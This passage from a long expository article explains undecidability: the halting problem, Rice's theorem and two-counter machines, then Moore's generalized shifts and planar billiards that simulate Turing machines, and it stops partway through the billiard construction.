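# Undecidability in dynamical systems and robot games: when prediction and winning strategies cannot be computed

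## What it means that a question cannot be computed

A yes-or-no question about a class of inputs is decidable if a single algorithm halts with the right answer for every input, and undecidable if no such algorithm exists. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently found the first undecidable questions in the 1930s, in logic. Mathematicians have since found others in algebra, in geometry and in the behaviour of systems whose rules are completely known. In 1990, Cristopher Moore described maps whose long-term motion no algorithm can predict, even from exact data. Michael Rabin had already described, in 1957, a game in which one player has a winning strategy but no program can play one. Niskanen, Potapov and Reichert (2016) proved that no algorithm can determine the winner of every two-dimensional robot game, in which two players take turns adding vectors to a position on a grid.

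None of these systems involves chance, and each step is easy to compute. The difficulty comes from questions about their behavior over unlimited time, and stating it properly requires a precise definition of an algorithm.

### Turing machines

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) based his machine on a person calculating on squared paper, who has finitely many states of mind and can see only a limited number of squares at once. The machine has a finite set of states and a tape of squares, each blank or containing one symbol. It scans one square at each step. A finite transition table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next for each combination of state and scanned symbol. In the version now standard, the machine stops when it enters a special state.

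The following table, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, defines a Turing machine that adds two numbers. A block of n + 1 ones stands for the number n, and a single 0 separates the two blocks.

| State | Scanning 0 | Scanning 1 |
|---|---|---|
| q1 | (never happens) | write 0, go right, enter q2 |
| q2 | write 1, go right, enter q3 | write 1, go right, stay in q2 |
| q3 | write 0, go right, enter q4 | write 1, go left, stay in q3 |
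| q4 | (never happens) | write 0, go right, halt |

For 1 + 1, the tape starts as 11011, with the machine on the leftmost 1. In state q1 the machine erases that 1, and in q2 it moves right and fills the gap, which leaves 01111. In q3 it moves back to the left end, and in q4 it erases one more 1. After eight steps it halts with 00111 on the tape, where the three 1s stand for 2.

Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that any function a step-by-step method can compute can also be computed by a Turing machine. The thesis has no strict proof because it equates an informal idea with a formal one, but nobody has produced a counterexample. A Turing machine has unlimited tape and time, so a function can count as computable even if computing it would take more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. If the thesis holds, a task that no Turing machine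 can do is also beyond any computer that anyone could build, however much time and memory it has.

Turing also showed how to write each transition table as a whole number. For example, his machine for printing 010101… forever becomes a 47-digit number. Programs can therefore be inputs to other programs, and Turing used this to design a universal machine, which takes the description of any other machine and simulates it.

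### The halting problem

Given a program p and an input x, does p ever stop when it runs on x? Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, sketches the now usual proof that no algorithm answers this for every p and x. Suppose one did. Then a programmer could use it to write a new program H, which takes a number x, finds out whether program number x halts on input x, and does the opposite: H loops for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. In short,

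H halts on x ⟺ program x does not halt on x.

But H is also a program, so it has its own number. If x is that number, H halts exactly when it does not halt, which is a contradiction. The rest of H is routine programming, so the supposed algorithm cannot exist. The argument is called "diagonal" because, in a table with a row for each program and a column for each input, H differs from every row where that row crosses the diagonal, so H cannot be any of the rows.

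Turing asked a slightly different question, whether a machine goes on printing digits for ever. He worried that a bare contradiction would leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he showed where the construction fails. His machine works through all machine descriptions in order and copies one digit from each machine that prints for ever. When it reaches its own description, it gets stuck, because to find the next digit it must first find that same digit.

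An algorithm can confirm that p halts on x by running it until it stops. An algorithm can also list all the programs that halt. It works in rounds, running the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on. Whenever a program stops, the algorithm adds its number to the list. The halting problem is therefore semi-decidable, which means that an algorithm confirms every "yes" in finite time but may run for ever when the answer is "no".

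Waiting cannot confirm that a program runs forever, since a program that has run for a billion steps may stop at the next one. No other method can confirm every case of non-halting either. If one existed, we could run it alongside the program, alternating steps between them. Eventually either the program would halt or the method would confirm that it never will, which would decide the halting problem, and that is impossible. Many endless runs are still easy to recognise. For example, a machine that returns to exactly the same state, tape contents and head position must repeat forever.

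### One algorithm, infinitely many cases

Only an infinite class of questions can be undecidable in this sense. Poonen points out that for any single yes-or-no question, some algorithm outputs the correct answer, even if nobody knows which one. It is either the program that prints YES or the program that prints NO. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a physics paper, extends the argument to any finite number ν of cases. There are 2^ν possible lists of answers, each printed by some program, and one of these programs gets every case right.

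This argument can look like a cheat because it doesn't help anyone find the answer. Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) cites a machine with 25 states that searches for a counterexample and halts if and only if the conjecture is false. Whether the machine halts has a definite answer, and a trivial program prints it, but no one yet knows which program is right. Undecidability, unlike this kind of ignorance, means that no single method works for the whole class of questions. It leaves open how many cases separate methods could settle.

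Turing considered the sequence whose n-th digit records whether n describes a machine that prints forever. He wrote that any given number of its digits might be calculable, "but not by a uniform process", and that after enough digits, getting more would require an essentially new method.

The work of Blanchard and colleagues comes close to this picture. They set out to find the largest number of steps that a two-symbol, five-state machine can take before halting if it starts on a tape of zeros. To do this, they had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. They wrote many partial algorithms, each of which works for some large family of machines. None of the algorithms could decide 13 of the machines, which needed individual proofs that they never halt. One of these enters its endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have found the loop by watching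 it run. The answer is 47,176,870 steps, and Coq, a program that verifies formal proofs, has checked the whole argument. The six-state case is already much harder. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, a page kept by the online collaboration behind the five-state proof, a machine found in June 2024, Antihydra, links the six-state value to a problem like Collatz's, about where a simple arithmetical rule leads when applied repeatedly.

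A correct answer may also have no proof in a given system of axioms. Blanchard and colleagues mention a machine with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard axiom system for set theory, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A stronger system may settle that case, but it will leave others open. Poonen derives this from undecidability. Suppose a program can list a system's axioms, and the system never proves a wrong answer to any question in some undecidable class. If the system settled every question in the class, an algorithm could search through all proofs until it found the answer, and the class would be decidable. The system must therefore leave some questions unsettled. There must be infinitely many of them, because an algorithm could store the answers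 to finitely many exceptions in a table.

### Reductions and Rice's theorem

Most undecidability proofs use a reduction, a computable translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer, rather than repeating the diagonal argument. For example, a reduction shows that no algorithm can decide whether a program ever prints the word "done". Given any program p and input x, one can build a new program that runs p on x with its output suppressed and prints "done" if that run ends. The new program prints the word exactly when p halts on x. An algorithm for the printing question would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. The translation must go from the problem already proved undecidable to the new one, and this direction is easy to get backwards.

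The halting problem can be reduced to problems that seem to have nothing to do with computers. One of Poonen's examples is the Post correspondence problem, which starts with a finite collection of blocks, each with one string of letters on top and another on the bottom. The problem is to decide whether one can lay blocks in a row, using as many copies of each as needed, so that the top and bottom spell the same string. The two blocks a/ab and ba/a, for example, spell aba on both lines when placed side by side. The problem is undecidable for collections in general because from any program one can construct a collection that has a matching row if and only if the program halts.

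Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that reductions like the "done" one work for almost every question about what programs do. His theorem concerns properties of a program's input–output behaviour, meaning which inputs it halts on and what it outputs for them. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

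We can assume that a program which never halts on any input lacks the property, since otherwise we can argue about the opposite property instead. Let g be a program that has the property. Given p and x, we build a program that first runs p on x and then, if p halts, behaves like g on its own input. If p halts on x, the combined program has the same input–output behaviour as g, so it has the property. If p runs forever, the combined program never halts on any input, so it lacks the property. A method for deciding the property would therefore also decide whether p halts on x.

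Rice's theorem applies only to properties of the function a program computes, though people often quote it as if no algorithm could establish anything about programs. An algorithm can check a program's text, such as its length or whether it contains a certain instruction. The theorem also doesn't cover running time, because a fast and a slow program can compute the same function. We can decide whether a program stops on input 7 within a thousand steps by running it for a thousand steps. A question that is undecidable for all programs can also be decidable for a restricted set of them. For example, in a restricted language where every loop has a fixed limit, every program halts.

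### A machine with two counters

For reductions to motion and games, a Turing machine has too many moving parts. Marvin Minsky's two-counter machine has only a finite set of states and two counters holding non-negative whole numbers. In the form that Niskanen and colleagues use, each state except the halting one either adds 1 to a counter or tests a counter, subtracting 1 if it is positive and taking a different exit if it is zero. Here is a small one, with counters c and d:

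- s0: add 1 to c and go to s1.
- s1: if c is positive, subtract 1 from it and go to s2; if c is zero, halt.
- s2: add 1 to d and go to s1.

Writing the state first and then the two counters, the run is

(s0; 0, 0) → (s1; 1, 0) → (s2; 0, 0) → (s1; 0, 1) → (halt; 0, 1).

In four steps, the machine puts a unit into c and moves it to d. If we change one instruction so that s2 leads back to s0, the machine never halts, and d grows by 1 every round. The simple test for loops would not detect this, because the machine never repeats a configuration, but we can still prove by reasoning that it runs forever.

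A machine with two counters can carry out any computation, given a suitable encoding of the input. The tape on each side of a Turing machine's head can be read as a whole number, and several numbers a, b, c can be stored as the single number 2^a · 3^b · 5^c. To add 1 to a, the machine doubles this number by emptying one counter and adding 2 to the other for every unit it removes. The simulation is extremely slow, but decidability does not depend on speed.

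The halting problem for two-counter machines is therefore undecidable, and so is the question of whether both counters ever return to zero together. These questions differ because a machine can reach (0, 0) without halting, as the run above does at s2. But one can alter any machine so that, after the start, both counters are zero only when it halts, which turns the first question into the second. The proof that robot games are undecidable uses the second question.

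### Reachability, games and strategies

A dynamical system is a set of states with a fixed rule for how each state changes over time. When time runs in steps, the rule is a map F from the set of states X to itself, and F^n(x) is the state n steps after x. When time is continuous, there is a map φ_t for each length of time t. The map φ_0 leaves every state unchanged, and φ_{t+s} = φ_t ∘ φ_s, so moving for s and then for t is the same as moving for t + s. *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (Miranda and Ramos, 2025) points out that every Turing machine is a dynamical system in discrete time. Each state of this system is a whole configuration of the machine, made up of the tape, internal state and head position.

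The reachability problem for such a system is to decide, given a starting state x and a target region Y, whether F^n(x) lies in Y for some n. The halting problem is a special case in which the target is the set of halting configurations. A system is Turing complete if its motion reproduces, step by step, a machine that can run any program. Miranda and Ramos require that an algorithm can encode configurations as states of the system, because otherwise the encoding could do the computing instead of the motion. Reachability is undecidable for any Turing complete system, such as Moore's maps. The system is fixed, but the problem has infinitely many cases because each program and input has its own starting state.

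A game adds an opponent to the reachability problem. In a two-player game with perfect information, both players see the whole position and every earlier move. A strategy is a rule that determines a player's every move, and a winning strategy wins against all possible replies. Suppose Adam and Eve take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of six, Adam begins, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Eve has a winning strategy, which is to take two stones when Adam takes one and one stone when he takes two, so that each round removes three. While reachability requires only a single path to the target, Eve's strategy must include a reply to every move Adam could make at each turn until the game ends.

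Both the winner of a game and a winning strategy can be uncomputable. In robot games, no algorithm can determine from the lists of moves and the starting position, in every case, whether Eve has a winning strategy. Rabin's game is a single game, so the question of who wins it cannot be undecidable, and the answer is known. But a strategy for it must give a move in infinitely many positions, so it is possible that no program can compute a winning strategy.

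## How a simple map of the plane can carry out any computation

By 1990, researchers had shown that systems with very many parts can compute, including gases of hard spheres and cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once by the same local rule. In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, Cristopher Moore (1990) showed that a single point moving in a square can behave like a Turing machine. He found the rule for moving the point by modifying the horseshoe map, a standard example of chaos.

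### The horseshoe

Stephen Smale's horseshoe map stretches a square into a long strip, bends the strip into a horseshoe and lays it back across the square. Two separate bands of the square, band 0 and band 1, land back inside it. Most points leave the square sooner or later. The points that stay in it for all time, past and future, form a Cantor set, a dust of infinitely many points with gaps between them. Each point of the dust has an address, which is a sequence of digits that is infinite in both directions:

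a = … a₋₂ a₋₁ . a₀ a₁ a₂ …

The digit a₀ gives the band the point is in now, a₁ the band it will be in after one step, and a₋₁ the band it was in one step ago. Each step moves every digit one place to the left relative to the dot, so the old a₁ becomes the new a₀. The horseshoe therefore acts on addresses as the shift map σ.

Measuring the starting point gives only some of its digits. If we know the first 20 digits to the right of the dot, all of them have moved to the left after 20 steps, and we can no longer tell which band the point is in. Predicting t steps ahead requires roughly t digits. Small errors grow exponentially, which is why the horseshoe counts as chaotic. Moore notes that horseshoes occur in damped pendulums, in particle beams in accelerators and in every chaotic Hamiltonian system, a type of system that conserves energy.

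With exact data, however, prediction is trivial, and Moore calls the system "chaotic, but not complex". The i-th digit after t steps is the (i + t)-th digit now, so we can look it up. Some questions about unlimited time are just as easy. A point returns to its starting place after n steps exactly when its sequence repeats the same n digits forever, so we can list all 2^n such points. For n = 2 they are (0), (1), (01) and (10), where brackets mark a block that repeats forever.

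### Generalized shifts

To get more complex motion, Moore let the rule rewrite a few digits before it shifts the sequence. He defined a generalized shift as a map of the form

Φ: a → σ^F(a) (a ⊕ G(a)).

G(a) is a finite block of digits, and the symbol ⊕ means that this block replaces the digits around the dot. F(a) is a whole number that gives the size of the shift, to the left if it is positive and to the right if it is negative. Both depend only on a finite number of digits near the dot, the "domain of dependence", so a finite table defines the whole rule. Moore's main example reads the three digits a₋₁.a₀a₁:

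| Digits read | Digits written (G) | Shift (F) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.11 | −1 (right) |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | +1 (left) |
| 0.10 | 1.11 | +1 (left) |
| 0.11 | 0.00 | −1 (right) |
| 1.00 | 0.01 | +1 (left) |
| 1.01 | 0.10 | −1 (right) |
| 1.10 | 0.11 | +1 (left) |
| 1.11 | 0.01 | −1 (right) |

The sequence (0)1.1(0), written out as …0001.1000…, is a fixed point of the map. The map replaces the digits around the dot, 1.10, with 0.11, which gives …0000.1100…. It then shifts this sequence one place to the left, which gives …0001.1000… again.

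The sequence (0)10.101(0) takes seven steps to return to itself, and it uses each of the other seven rows once:

| Sequence | Read | Written | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0)10.101(0) | 0.10 | 1.11 | left |
| (0)111.11(0) | 1.11 | 0.01 | right |
| (0)11.001(0) | 1.00 | 0.01 | left |
| (0)100.11(0) | 0.11 | 0.00 | right |
| (0)10.(0) | 0.00 | 0.11 | right |
| (0)1.011(0) | 1.01 | 0.10 | right |
| (0).0101(0) | 0.01 | 1.01 | left |
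| (0)10.101(0) | | | |

The horseshoe has cycles of every length, and a simple formula gives the number of each length. The cycles of this map are much less regular. Moore's list begins with two fixed points, two cycles of period 7 and an infinite family with periods 16, 17, 18 and so on.

### Eight rectangles

To turn the rule for sequences into a rule for points, we can read each half of a sequence as a binary fraction. The digits to the right of the dot give the height, y = 0.a₀a₁a₂…, and the digits to the left, read outwards from the dot, give the horizontal position, x = 0.a₋₁a₋₂a₋₃…. Every sequence is then a point in a square with sides of length 1. (Moore uses the horseshoe's own folded labelling, in which rewriting a digit reflects part of the square, but plain binary makes the arithmetic easier.)

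The digits a₋₁, a₀ and a₁ confine the point to a rectangle half a unit wide and a quarter of a unit high, so the eight rows of the table divide the square into eight rectangles. In the rectangle for 1.10, changing a₋₁ from 1 to 0 subtracts 1/2 from x, and changing a₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1/4 to y. The left shift then carries a 1 across the dot. This doubles y and subtracts 1, and it halves x and adds 1/2. Altogether,

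(x, y) → (x/2 + 1/4, 2y − 1/2).

The sequence (0)1.1(0) is the centre of the square, (1/2, 1/2), and the formula leaves it where it is.

The other rows also give linear formulas, each with its own constants. A row that shifts left makes its rectangle twice as tall and half as wide, and the four resulting pieces fill the top half of the square. A row that shifts right makes its rectangle twice as wide and half as tall, and the four resulting strips run across the whole square and fill the bottom half. Apart from points on the edges, the pieces cover the square without overlapping, so the map is one-to-one and onto.

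The map jumps at the borders between rectangles, but the Cantor set has gaps between its pieces, and a smooth map can bend from one piece to the next within these gaps. Moore gave the details in a longer 1991 paper on generalized shifts. Smoothness was a reason for choosing generalized shifts. A cellular automaton changes digits everywhere at once, and Moore points out that, as a map of the Cantor set, it is continuous but nowhere differentiable. A generalized shift moves the digits outside its domain of dependence without changing them.

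### A Turing machine as a moving point

A Turing machine also rewrites one small part of a long string and then moves one place. Its internal state is the only thing that a sequence of tape symbols leaves out, so Moore writes the state s into the sequence, just to the right of the dot:

… t₋₂ t₋₁ . s t₀ t₁ t₂ …

The scanned symbol t₀ comes next, followed by the rest of the tape. Suppose the machine writes t₀′, enters state s′ and moves right. The generalized shift then replaces s t₀ with t₀′ s′ and moves the sequence one place to the left. If the machine moves left instead, the generalized shift replaces t₋₁ . s t₀ with s′ . t₋₁ t₀′ and moves the sequence one place to the right. In both cases the new state is then just to the right of the dot. The rule depends on only three symbols, so its table is finite.

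The adding machine from the previous section can serve as an example. Let the tape symbols 0 and 1 keep their own digits, let 2, 3, 4 and 5 stand for the states q1 to q4, and let 9 stand for the halting state. If we read the sequences as decimal fractions instead of binary ones, the calculation of 1 + 1 becomes the path of a point:

| Step | Sequence | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0).211011(0) | 0 | 0.211011 |
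| 1 | (0).31011(0) | 0 | 0.31011 |
| 2 | (0)1.3011(0) | 0.1 | 0.3011 |
| 3 | (0)11.411(0) | 0.11 | 0.411 |
| 4 | (0)1.4111(0) | 0.1 | 0.4111 |
| 5 | (0).41111(0) | 0 | 0.41111 |
| 6 | (0).401111(0) | 0 | 0.401111 |
| 7 | (0).51111(0) | 0 | 0.51111 |
| 8 | (0).9111(0) | 0 | 0.9111 |

In step 1 the machine is in state q1 and scans a 1, so it writes 0, moves right and enters q2. For the point, this means

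(x, y) → (x/10, 10y − 1.8),

and the same formula applies to every point whose height begins 0.21. In step 4 the machine moves left in state q3, with a 1 on the scanned square and another 1 to the left of it. The formula is then (x, y) → (10x − 1, y/10 + 0.37). A move to the right stretches the square vertically by a factor of ten and squeezes it horizontally, and a move to the left does the opposite. The machine has halted when the height is 0.9 or more, and the three 1s after the 9 are the answer, 2.

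This small machine is easy to predict, but the same construction works for a universal machine. If that machine needs more than ten symbols, we use a larger base. Its table is still finite, so its map has finitely many linear pieces. All programs share this one map and differ only in where the point starts.

### What becomes undecidable

Let A be the region of the square where the state digit is the halting state. A program halts exactly when its starting point eventually enters A, so no algorithm can decide for every starting point whether it will. The set of points that eventually enter A is the basin of attraction of A. This basin is undecidable, or "not recursive" in Moore's terms, but like the halting problem it is semi-decidable.

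A program and its input occupy a finite stretch of tape, with zeros on both sides, so the starting point's coordinates have finitely many digits and we can write them down exactly. The argument therefore does not depend on measurement error.

Moore extends the result to periodic points by "coding tricks" and Rice's theorem. One way is to change the universal machine so that it starts in a special state and keeps an untouched copy of its program and input. If the program halts, the machine erases its working, restores the original tape and returns to the special state, which it never enters in any other way. The starting point is then periodic if and only if the program halts. So no algorithm can decide whether a given point is periodic, although for the horseshoe we can list the periodic points.

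A similar change to the machine makes it impossible to decide whether nearby points go on separating. In the binary example, each left shift doubles the vertical distance between two nearby points and each right shift halves it, as long as both points stay in the same rectangles. If S_t is the total of the F values over t steps, vertical distances grow by a factor of 2^(S_t). When S_t is negative, horizontal distances grow instead. For a Turing machine, S_t is how many squares the machine has moved to the right overall. Suppose the machine returns to its first square after each step of the program it simulates, and moves right forever if the program halts. If the program halts, S_t eventually grows by 1 at every step, and nearby points separate exponentially. If it never halts, S_t keeps returning to zero.

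Moore concludes that even whether a map is chaotic is undecidable. This can hold only over a whole class of maps, since for a single map the question has one fixed answer. He reaches a similar conclusion about basins. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide from a machine's table whether the set of sequences on which it halts is non-empty, infinite or dense.

Later work confirmed that such questions about the whole map are hard. In *Dynamics, Information and Computation*, Delvenne (2005) treated Turing machines as dynamical systems whose tapes may hold any symbols and need not be blank outside a finite region. He proved that their topological entropy, which measures how fast the variety of possible trajectories grows with time, is undecidable. Positive entropy is a common test for chaos, so his theorem supports Moore's conclusion. Delvenne also describes Hooper's 1966 result that no algorithm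 can decide whether a machine has any configuration from which it never halts. The equivalent question for a map of the square is whether any point of the Cantor set avoids A forever.

Some Turing machines without a halting state have no periodic configuration. In 2002, Blondel, Cassaigne and Nichitiu gave an example with six states and four symbols that never repeats a configuration, whatever is on its tape. This disproved Petr Kůrka's 1997 conjecture that every Turing machine without a halting state has at least one periodic configuration. When Delvenne wrote, it was still an open question whether an algorithm can recognise all machines that have none.

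### Why exact data do not help

Chaos limits prediction because we lack information about the starting point. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) gives the example of a tornado forecaster who does not know the exact state of the atmosphere and has limited computing power. Removing both limits would solve the forecaster's problem and every problem about the horseshoe described so far. But some questions about Moore's maps would remain undecidable even if the starting point were known exactly and the computer had unlimited time and memory.

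Predicting the eight-row map takes even less information about the starting point than predicting the horseshoe. In Moore's simulations, its dot wandered left and right like a diffusing gas particle, and S_t grew roughly as the square root of t. Over 100 steps, an error in the horseshoe grows by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, but in a map with S_t = √t it grows by only 2^10, or about 1,000. Predicting such a map for 10,000 steps takes on the order of 100 digits of the starting point, compared with 10,000 for the horseshoe. In other generalized shifts, S_t grows only as the logarithm of t, and errors grow as a power of t. By the usual test of exponential separation, these maps are less unpredictable than the horseshoe. Generalized shifts are difficult because of the work needed to turn the digits into a prediction, which for the horseshoe only requires looking up a digit.

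Moore's undecidability proof applies to the generalized shifts that encode a universal machine. Even for these shifts, we can predict the state after a fixed number of steps by applying the rule that many times. Moore studied the eight-row map by simulation, and he does not claim that it can run every program.

The basins of these maps also have no simple geometry. Many chaotic systems have fractal basins, whose boundaries look similar at every magnification, so physicists can describe them by how their structure scales. In a generalized shift that encodes a universal machine, magnifying the square around a point means fixing more digits of the tape. Longer tapes can hold longer programs, which can do things that no shorter program does. Moore therefore expects new behaviour at every scale of magnification, with no scaling law that eventually holds. He adds that long-term averages become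 impossible to compute, including the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby points separate. Physicists can calculate such quantities quickly and accurately for the horseshoe.

### Computational irreducibility

Moore says that the best one can do to find out whether a point ever enters A is to simulate the system and see what happens. He identifies this with what Stephen Wolfram had already called computational irreducibility. Wolfram's *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985) starts from the fact that much of physics consists of shortcuts. For instance, a formula for a planet's orbit lets us calculate its position in a thousand years without working through the positions in between. Wolfram argues that a shortcut is possible only if the computer that takes it can perform more sophisticated computations than the system can. If the system is a universal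 computer, no computer can be more sophisticated in this sense, and the only general way to find out what the system will do is to follow it step by step.

Irreducibility and undecidability differ, though the first helps to explain the second. Irreducibility concerns how much work it takes to predict a system's state at a fixed time. In one of Wolfram's examples, a cellular automaton starts from a small pattern of cells. We can always find out whether the pattern has died out after a given number of steps by running the automaton for that many steps. But if the automaton is universal, there is no upper limit on how long we might have to wait to learn whether the pattern ever dies out, so its fate is undecidable. If the automaton has a fixed, finite number of cells, the fate is always decidable because the automaton must eventually repeat a state, but finding the answer may still take impractically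 long.

Many starting points of Moore's maps still allow a quick answer, so the theorem about these maps does not show that simulation is always the best method. Wolfram notes that one computer may do in a single step what takes another two, so "no shortcut" cannot mean that every step must be followed separately.

Wolfram also suggested that irreducibility is common in nature and that systems with shortcuts may be the exception. He offered this as a thesis and admitted that the known constructions of universal computers in physical systems were "arcane". Moore's maps do not settle the matter, since Moore calls his systems "somewhat contrived", but they show that undecidability can occur with very few variables. Moore thought it plausible that the motion of three bodies under gravity is equally complex, and he designed a system of mirrors in which a single bouncing particle follows any given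 generalized shift.

### Which systems count as computers

In *Undecidable dynamics* (1990), a commentary in *Nature* on Moore's paper, Bennett cites earlier computing systems by Fredkin and Toffoli, who used colliding spheres, and by Omohundro, who used differential equations. As such examples accumulated, researchers proposed more definitions of what it means for a system to compute. Most followed the pattern of the Turing machine, with a starting point, a trajectory and a halting region. In *Decidability and Universality in Symbolic Dynamical Systems* (2006), Delvenne, Kůrka and Blondel argued that this pattern can give absurd results and proposed a general definition for systems whose states are sequences of symbols.

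Their main counterexample, which Durand and Róka had noticed earlier, is the plain shift. Suppose we run a universal machine and record its state and scanned symbol at every step as an infinite sequence. An algorithm can find any digit of this sequence by running the machine for long enough. If we use the sequence as a starting point for the shift, the halting state reaches the dot if and only if the program halts. Whether a point reaches a region is therefore undecidable even for the shift, although the shift only reads out an answer already in its starting point.

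This example weakens the contrast between the horseshoe and Moore's maps, but they still differ for simple starting points. If the coordinates are rational numbers, the digits eventually repeat, so we can tell whether the shift will ever bring a given block to the dot by checking the digits up to the end of the first repetition. Moore's reachability question is undecidable even for rational coordinates. His maps carry out the computation as the point moves, and the starting point holds only the program and its input.

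Delvenne and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the user fix only finitely many digits of the starting point. They then ask whether some point in a starting set U, defined by finitely many digits, ever reaches a target set V of the same kind. More generally, an observer with finitely many internal states tracks which of several regions the point is in at each step, and they ask whether some trajectory can bring the observer to a chosen state. A system is universal if every semi-decidable problem reduces to questions of this form about it. The observer must be this simple because a more powerful one could do the computing itself, and then even a system in which nothing moves would count as universal. For a similar reason, each step of the system must be computable.

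The question about U and V remains undecidable even when only finitely many digits of the starting point are fixed and the rest of the Turing machine's tape can contain anything. Delvenne and colleagues show this by placing a marker at each end of the program and its input. When the machine runs out of room between the markers, it moves one outwards and overwrites whatever was there, so the symbols beyond the markers never affect the computation. The construction still assumes that every later step is exact.

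Under this definition, the shadowing property separates the horseshoe from systems that compute. A system has this property if any trajectory with a small enough error at each step stays close to some exact trajectory. The horseshoe has it, and Delvenne and colleagues prove that no system of symbols with the property is universal. An algorithm can always confirm that some point of U reaches V by searching through longer and longer trajectories. With shadowing, it can also confirm that no point does. If no exact trajectory leads from U to V, then for some size of error, no trajectory with errors of that size does either. For each size of error there are only finitely many small regions to check, so the algorithm can try smaller and smaller errors until it finds a size that rules out every trajectory from U to V. Since it can confirm either answer, the question is decidable.

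Researchers had often suggested that computation occurs at the "edge of chaos", in systems that are neither very simple nor chaotic. Delvenne and colleagues constructed a system that is both universal and chaotic by a standard definition. Its states are sequences of 0s, 1s and a separator §, and its rule is the plain shift, but certain sequences are forbidden. Unless a separator comes first, a block encoding the number n must be followed by more zeros than the number of steps a universal machine takes to halt on n before the next 1 can appear. If the machine never halts on n, no 1 can appear before a separator, so it is undecidable whether one can. The separators allow any permitted finite block to follow any other, which gives the system its chaotic mixing.

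Chaos is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for universality, but some sensitivity to the starting point is necessary. Delvenne and colleagues prove that if small differences from any starting point stay small forever in a symbolic system, all the questions in their framework are decidable. They suggest replacing "edge of chaos" with "edge of shadowing property".

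## Computation in billiards, potentials and fluids

A map of the square gives a point's next position but no mechanism for moving it there. In the same 1990 paper, Moore proposed a mechanism called a billiard, in which a single particle travels in straight lines and bounces off fixed mirrors. The particle moves at constant speed and leaves each mirror at the same angle at which it arrived.

### One particle among mirrors

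In Moore's design, the particle passes upward through a horizontal square in three-dimensional space, crossing it at the point (x, y) of the map. Mirrors must then guide the particle round and up through the square again at the map's next point. For the eight-row map of the previous section, the mirrors must double one coordinate, halve the other and shift both by constants.

Flat mirrors can do the shifting. For the stretching, Moore uses pairs of parabolic mirrors that share a focus. A parabolic mirror sends every ray parallel to its axis through its focus, and it makes every ray that comes from the focus parallel to the axis. Suppose the two mirrors have focal lengths f and f′. A ray that arrives at distance h from the axis passes through the focus at an angle θ to the axis, where h = 2f tan(θ/2), and it leaves the second mirror at distance h′ = 2f′ tan(θ/2). Therefore

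h′ = (f′/f) h.

The stretch is exactly linear, as the map requires. A mirror that curves in only one direction, like a trough, stretches only one coordinate, so one pair of mirrors can double x while another halves y. Each rectangle of the map needs its own set of mirrors. The map of a universal machine has finitely many rectangles, so finitely many mirrors are enough.

Moore then replaces the walls with a smooth potential, an energy that rises steeply where the walls were, so that the particle slows down and turns instead of bouncing. He states this step in one sentence, without proof. According to Miranda and Ramos, as the potential gets steeper, the motion converges to that of the billiard over any finite time, except on paths that graze a wall. The halting problem concerns unlimited time, so this convergence alone does not show that the motion in any particular smooth potential is undecidable.

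Terence Tao studied Newton's equation for a particle in a potential V, q̈ = −∇V(q), where both the potential and the space in which the particle moves can be chosen. He proved that such systems can contain an exact copy of any smooth flow on a compact space, as long as the flow never stands still and meets one further geometric condition (described in González-Prieto, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2025, *Universality in computable dynamical systems*).

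Moore's billiard needs three dimensions because the map uses two coordinates, one for each half of the tape, and the particle travels in a third. Moore suspected that systems with fewer dimensions might be too simple to perform computation, and remarked that much less complexity seems possible with one degree of freedom. For example, the position of a particle on a line with a fixed energy determines its speed, so it can only keep going one way or swing back and forth over the same stretch.

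Researchers first made planar billiards compute by adding features such as many balls or moving walls. Jakoby, Mohanty and Schindelhauer proved that light rays in a plane can carry out any computation with thin lenses and flat mirrors, answering a question Reif and colleagues asked in 1994. Their proof uses the standard approximation for rays close to a lens's axis.

### A table in the plane

In a December 2025 paper, since revised, Miranda and Ramos showed that one particle bouncing off fixed walls is enough to simulate any reversible Turing machine (reversibility is explained below). For each such machine, they construct a bounded planar table on which the particle's motion reproduces the computation step by step.

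The particle now crosses a line instead of a square, so a single number must hold the whole tape. If tₙ is the symbol on square n, either 0 or 1, the number is

x_t = 2 (t₀/3 + t₋₁/3² + t₁/3³ + t₋₂/3⁴ + …).

The right half of the tape supplies the odd-numbered base-3 digits, and the left half supplies the even-numbered ones. For example, a tape with 1s on squares 0 and 1 and 0s everywhere else becomes 2/3 + 2/27 = 20/27. Any tape with finitely many 1s gives a fraction whose denominator is a power of 3.

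Moore kept the machine's head in one place and moved the tape. With the two halves interleaved, moving the tape would push the odd digits one way and the even digits the other. Miranda and Ramos saw no physical way to do this, so they move the head instead. Each head position k has its own interval within the unit interval, of length 3^(−1−|k|). The interval for k = 0 runs from 1/3 to 2/3, the one for k = 1 from 7/9 to 8/9, and the one for k = −1 from 1/9 to 2/9. The remaining intervals get closer to 0 or 1 as |k| grows. Miranda and Ramos scale the tape's number to fit the interval for the current head position. In the example, the particle crosses at 1/3 + 20/81 = 47/81 when the head is on square 0, and at 7/9 + 20/243 = 209/243 when it is on square 1.

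A move to the right takes x to 3x if k is negative and to x/3 + 2/3 otherwise. The second formula turns 47/81 into 209/243. These two linear formulas cover all the head positions, so parabolic walls like Moore's can carry out the move.

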